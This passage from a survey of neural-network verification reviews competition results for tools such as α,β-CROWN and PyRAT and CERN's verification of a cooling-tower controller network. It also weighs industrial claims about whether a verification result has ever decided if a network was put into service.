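Certified training is meant to make networks easier to verify. The training objective includes a bound on the worst case within a small distance of each example, as in the power-flow study that trained against a penalty. For a new benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and these alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

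The time-out rate was highest, at 14.3%, for the wider of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel value. It was 6.6% for the narrower one. These time-outs make it unclear which network is more robust. α,β-CROWN proved that the narrower network labels 66.0% of the images correctly and robustly, compared with 60.3% for the wider one. If all the unresolved images turned out to be robust, the wider network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

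The competition used 60 of these checks, chosen to include many hard ones, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and received the full 100 points because it did best, so the scaled score measures how a tool compares with the other tools but not how much of the problem it can solve.

### From 2024 to 2026

α,β-CROWN won all three years, while the regular track grew from 12 benchmarks to 24 and the number of ranked tools rose from eight to 13. The share of regular instances it solved fell slightly, from 95% in 2025 to 94% in 2026, as harder sets such as the traffic signs joined the regular track.

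Fourteen of the regular benchmarks appeared under the same name in both years. On these, the number of instances α,β-CROWN solved rose from 2,504 to 2,536 of 2,628. Nearly all of the gain came from CIFAR-100, where the number rose from 129 to 160. Some benchmark proposers draw new random instances each year, so smaller differences are weak evidence of a change in the tool.

Four of the fourteen are application sets: MetaRoom, cersyve, safeNLP and NN4Sys. α,β-CROWN solved every instance but one in both years, so these sets can no longer measure progress among the best tools. Other tools still solve fewer instances but are improving. On NN4Sys, PyRAT went from 40 solved instances to 163 of 194, perhaps partly because it moved to a machine with a graphics processor.

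Marabou came third in 2024 but is missing from the results of the next two years. The competition therefore provides little recent evidence about the tool used for many of the proofs described here.

### What a test of readiness would need

The competition is hard to replace as a test of tools because the organisers run every program themselves, re-run the counterexamples and publish the results. Agreement between tools also adds confidence. For example, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all of safeNLP, with the same 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These results are a good place for a company to start when choosing which verifier to try first.

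The industrial benchmarks are a weak measure of whether a verifier is ready for product development, because a product usually has to meet all of its requirements and solving most instances is not enough. If a product had 20 properties and the verifier had an independent 94% chance of solving each one, it would solve all 20 only about 29% of the time. Some of those answers might be counterexamples, and the engineers would then have to fix the network and verify it again.

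A readiness test would have to use the network that will run in the product, including its arithmetic, without merging or shrinking any part of it to suit the tools. The people responsible for the product would write the properties and choose the ranges before anyone ran a verifier or an attack. They would also explain which situations those ranges leave out. Engineers who had not developed the tool would then run it with its standard settings. The test would report how many requirements they proved, how long the work took and what they did about each counterexample.

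It would also require proofs that another program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. For the two-ReLU network in the first section, a checker would only need to confirm the upper bounds on h1 and h2 and their sum, without repeating the solver's search. For a larger network, the verifier would record a similar calculation for each case it split off, and the checker would also confirm that no case was missing. The user would then have to trust only the short checking program, even if an AI tool had written the verifier.

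## Has a verification result ever decided whether a network was put into service?

A search outside aviation found no case in which a proof or a counterexample decided whether a neural network went into service. The search covered CERN, the French research institute CEA-List and the Confiance.ai programme, the software companies MathWorks and Safe Intelligence, and surveys of practitioners. It did not cover Imandra, a company that sells automated reasoning software. It also left out regulators' approval summaries for AI medical devices, the safety cases of driverless-car operators, and reports by grid and network operators. Companies and regulators would be most likely to record such a decision in those documents, so the question remains open for medical devices, driverless cars, power grids and internet services.

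### A cooling tower at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, came closest to making a network's use depend on verification. Cooling towers supply cold water to CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, by spraying warm water into the air. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. A controller picks the mode and fan speed to keep the water temperature within strict limits while using as little energy as possible.

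One way to do this is to predict the tower's behaviour and solve an optimisation problem at every step. That takes a lot of memory and computing power for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small, rugged computer that runs many industrial plants. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines a network that imitates the optimiser. The network receives three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight units.

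The researchers used three programs to search for six kinds of input: CERN's own tool PLCverif, which checks the code that will run on the PLC, the SMT solver Z3, and the exact verifier nnenum. The first two rows give average times over several searches.

| Inputs searched for | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select a given mode | 82 min | 8 min | under 1 s | yes |
| Give a fan speed in a given range | 103 min | 29 min | under 1 s | yes |
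| Put the fan outside 60–100% in ventilation mode | 41 min | 17 min | not possible | yes |
| Leave ventilation mode although all temperatures are higher | 2 min | 12 min | under 1 s | yes |
| Cause a numerical overflow in the mode scores | 11 s | not possible | not possible | no |
| Change the mode after a small input change | 59 min | 47 min | not possible | yes |

An input found by a verifier does not always reveal a fault. If no input selected a particular mode, the design would probably contain a mistake. Inputs where a small change switches the mode mark the borders between modes, which must exist somewhere, as they did for the power-grid security classifiers.

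The third and fourth rows do point to faults. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues confirmed the fan-speed counterexample in a simulator of the Siemens PLC. The fourth result is less certain. In the published code, the fan-speed check treats mode 0 as ventilation, while the check on rising temperatures treats mode 2 as ventilation, so one of the printed checks tests the wrong mode. The printed fan-speed check also lacks a "not", so it would fail on every input where the network behaves correctly. These may only be printing errors, but they show how easily mistakes can occur when a property is written as code.

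Ordinary testing did surprisingly well. The researchers varied each temperature over a limited range in steps of a tenth of a degree, which gave 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Running the network on all of them took 288 seconds and showed whether each property held for those combinations. This works only because the network has so few inputs. With three more temperatures of the same ranges, the same test would take about two and a half years.

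Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that this network was not the final version and that verification would help them find a suitable one. Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) describe it as "NOT DEPLOYED YET" in their slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*. The slides are dated 2023 but list a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, so they may be somewhat newer. Both statements come from CERN staff and their collaborators, and no outside source confirms them, but CERN has little reason to understate its own progress. The researchers don't report that anyone retrained or discarded the network because of the counterexamples, so the documented use is at the first level, experiment only.

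CERN has a plan to give verification a larger role. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process in which engineers put a network into service only after verification has shown it to be safe, and then monitor it. If verification fails, they return to the specification or the model. At that time, CERN researchers were also still studying the robustness of a network that aligns crystal collimators, devices for handling the accelerator's beam.

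### PyRAT and Confiance.ai

PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation with repeated splitting. Its developer, CEA-List, names several industrial uses in *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*. One is a safety assessment of an anomaly detector for offshore drilling platforms, with the engineering company Technip Energies. Another, with the carmaker Renault, concerns a network that inspects welds on a production line, and a third concerns drones.

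CEA-List calls PyRAT "already deployed in industrial use cases". This means that engineers have applied the verifier to industrial networks, not that a network entered service because of a PyRAT proof. CEA-List gives no properties, network sizes or solving times for these uses, and doesn't mention any decision to release or withhold a network based on PyRAT's results. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) also refers in general terms to work with industrial partners. Both accounts come from PyRAT's developers, and neither Technip Energies nor Renault confirms them in the documents found.

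The institute also says that PyRAT can verify that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. This may be true for some networks, but PyRAT proved none of the 45 traffic-sign properties in the 2026 competition.

Confiance.ai, a French programme for trustworthy AI in industry, supported some of this work. CEA-List (2022) described it as an in-house project through which it was developing PyRAT, while IRT SystemX (2025), another French research institute, says that it led the programme. IRT SystemX presents a different tool, TADkit, as one of the results and calls it a demonstrator. TADkit combines more than ten methods for finding anomalies in measurements over time, and the partners included the gas company Air Liquide and the electronics company Thales. It can help engineers find bad data before they train a network, but it doesn't prove anything about the trained network.

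### MathWorks and Safe Intelligence

MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, has made verification much easier to buy. According to its *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox*, customers have been able to check robustness since the second release of 2022. A separate package now lets engineers run α,β-CROWN, an exact verifier, from within MATLAB.

MathWorks' documentation, *AI Verification*, uses worked examples to teach customers how to use the software. One covers the development of a network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, including the requirements, training, compression, verification and code for the device. Another covers a network that detects an irregular heartbeat, with steps for improving its robustness, testing it and recognising unfamiliar signals. Neither example describes a battery or heart monitor that a company released. The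 one case study in MathWorks' *AI Verification Library* concerns an aircraft system and names no customer.

In a customer account published by MathWorks, Mercedes-Benz wanted to replace physical sensors with networks that calculate the same quantities on engine controllers. The networks had to fit within the controllers' small memory and limited processor time. MathWorks credits tools that import the network and convert it to fixed-point arithmetic. The account therefore describes converting a network to run on a product's hardware, rather than proving properties of it.

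A proof would have to cover the fixed-point version of the network. After the 2024 competition, CEA-List still listed support for such compressed networks among its plans for PyRAT.

Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, founded the company Safe Intelligence in 2021. The company reports that it has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters against rotation, scaling and shifts of the image, according to the profile accompanying a talk by Cichra, in *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*. These classifiers are far larger than most networks in the application studies, but such changes involve only a few variables, however many pixels the image has.

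The company's method, H²V, relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the correct label's lead over the other labels can change by at most 0.5 per degree of rotation, and engineers test the classifier at every whole degree. Every angle is within half a degree of a tested one, so the lead can be at most 0.25 lower than at the nearest tested angle. If the lead is at least 0.3 at every tested angle, the label is correct at all angles in between. H²V uses a more general limit, called a Hölder condition, and a curve that reduces several variables to one. As in the similar check of power-grid stability, the assumed limit has to be high enough, so the profile describes the method as sound only under specified conditions.

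Amadeus Capital's *Safe Intelligence* states that the company's technology powers validation products in a range of fields. Amadeus is an investor in Safe Intelligence, so it isn't an independent source, and its statement about products on offer doesn't show what any customer decided. Safe Intelligence's newer product, Spec27, generates tests for AI applications from a description of how they should behave. It works without access to the model's weights, so it can't carry out the exact analysis described in the first section.

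### What developers rely on instead

Testing is the usual basis for releasing a medical device, according to Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device). They include employees of the device makers Fresenius Medical Care and Baxter, and of Runtime Verification, a company that offers formal verification. They describe how manufacturers test each unit of code, combine the units, deliberately cause faults to see whether the safety measures respond, and run the complete software on the device. At release, the manufacturer records every known remaining defect and justifies leaving it unfixed.

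Malhotra and colleagues want manufacturers to add proofs to this process, but for ordinary device software rather than neural networks. One example is a rule that an artificial pancreas must stop delivering insulin when glucose is at an unsafe level. A proof that the surrounding software always enforces this rule could protect the patient even if a network's glucose prediction were wrong, much as the braking monitor does in the cruise-control study. The group has a commercial interest in proofs. Its statement that most companies rely on testing is more believable in one respect, because it would gain from naming companies that already use proofs. But describing current practice as inadequate also helps the group sell the alternative.

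LatticeFlow AI's *Customer Stories* also describes testing, in this case for the Swiss energy provider Axpo. It reports that the company helped Axpo find hidden weaknesses in its models, improve them by relabelling a little data, and set up a repeatable validation process. This may well have changed which models Axpo used, but finding weaknesses is different from proving that none exist.

Runtime monitors are the other common substitute. MathWorks' library can build a monitor that compares incoming data with the training data, and can generate the code to run it on a device. MathWorks also promotes "constrained deep learning", in which the network's design guarantees a property, as it did for one of the glucose predictors.

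### Reasons practitioners give

Fink and colleagues say that a major difficulty at CERN is agreeing on the property to verify. A safety engineer sets a general requirement, a control engineer turns it into a specific limit, and an expert in formal methods rewrites that limit in a form the tool accepts. They often have to repeat this several times, partly because they use different technical languages. For example, control engineers want to know whether a temperature will settle near 30 °C, but that depends on the closed loop, and an ordinary network verifier can't check it without a model of the plant.

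IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not cover neural networks, according to Fink and colleagues. A manufacturer that follows it therefore has no established way to use a proof about a network as evidence. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, do recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

Network size is another obstacle. Fink and colleagues report that exact optimisation methods scale poorly on their own, but tools that combine them with bound propagation have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs. Tools that check the final program code, such as PLCverif, can express more kinds of property but slow down badly on large networks.

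The tools are also hard to operate. To use nnenum on the cooling-tower network, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to copy the weights by hand into another format and remove the final layer. They also had to split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output, so it could no longer check any property involving both the mode and the fan speed. They couldn't get α,β-CROWN or another verifier, VeriNet, to work because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. The group in Maynooth had similar difficulties, although the CERN network was tiny.

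Some tool builders agree that the software around the solvers is weak. Cordeiro and colleagues show that a robustness property that fits in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the competition's older file format. ONNX, the usual format for the networks, does not formally define what its operations compute. Its documentation explains convolution, for example, in a single sentence. An engineer may therefore verify a translated network that differs slightly from the one in the product.

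Sirman and colleagues write that training a network, finding a suitable property and proving it take a lot of time, which limits the appeal of verification to companies whose products have no safety-critical property. Galois, which specialises in formal methods, also acknowledges in *Formal methods + AI* that such analysis is much more difficult than testing and that not every model needs it. In the paper by Malhotra and colleagues, a project manager at Fresenius says that the people she has to convince are judged on delivery dates, not on the number of defects.

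### Unused or confidential?

The record may be thin because companies rarely let verification decide a release. Tool makers have a strong reason to publicise such a decision, and they name customers when they can. Some safety proofs for ordinary software are also public. Malhotra and colleagues cite the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, where proof replaced unit testing before the line opened in 1998, and a Canadian nuclear power station, where a regulator accepted proofs about the software that shuts down the reactors. Safety-critical industries can therefore publish this kind of evidence, at least when a public authority is involved.

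The other explanation is confidentiality. A company has little to gain from announcing that a counterexample delayed its product, and the details of a property could reveal how the product works. That may be why the researchers who worked on Audi's highway component gave so few details. CEA-List's short descriptions of its work with Renault and Technip Energies don't show whether the results decided a release, influenced it slightly or had no effect.

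Some decisions based on neural network verification tools may also not have been made yet, because products take years to develop. Reluplex appeared in 2017, and MathWorks began selling robustness checks in 2022. Malhotra and colleagues note that researchers began proving properties of programs in the 1960s, but the first safety cases built on such proofs date from around 1990.

The search found no success stories from the tool makers it covered, which is mild evidence that such decisions are rare, because these companies would want to publish one. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturers, which have no similar reason to publish. Interviews could help distinguish between the explanations, since people can often describe how a decision was made without naming the product. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) used 30 interviews to study verification of ordinary software, covering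 successes, failures, barriers and the place of verification in daily work. A similar study of neural networks would need to ask engineers whether they had ever held back or released a network because of a verifier's result.
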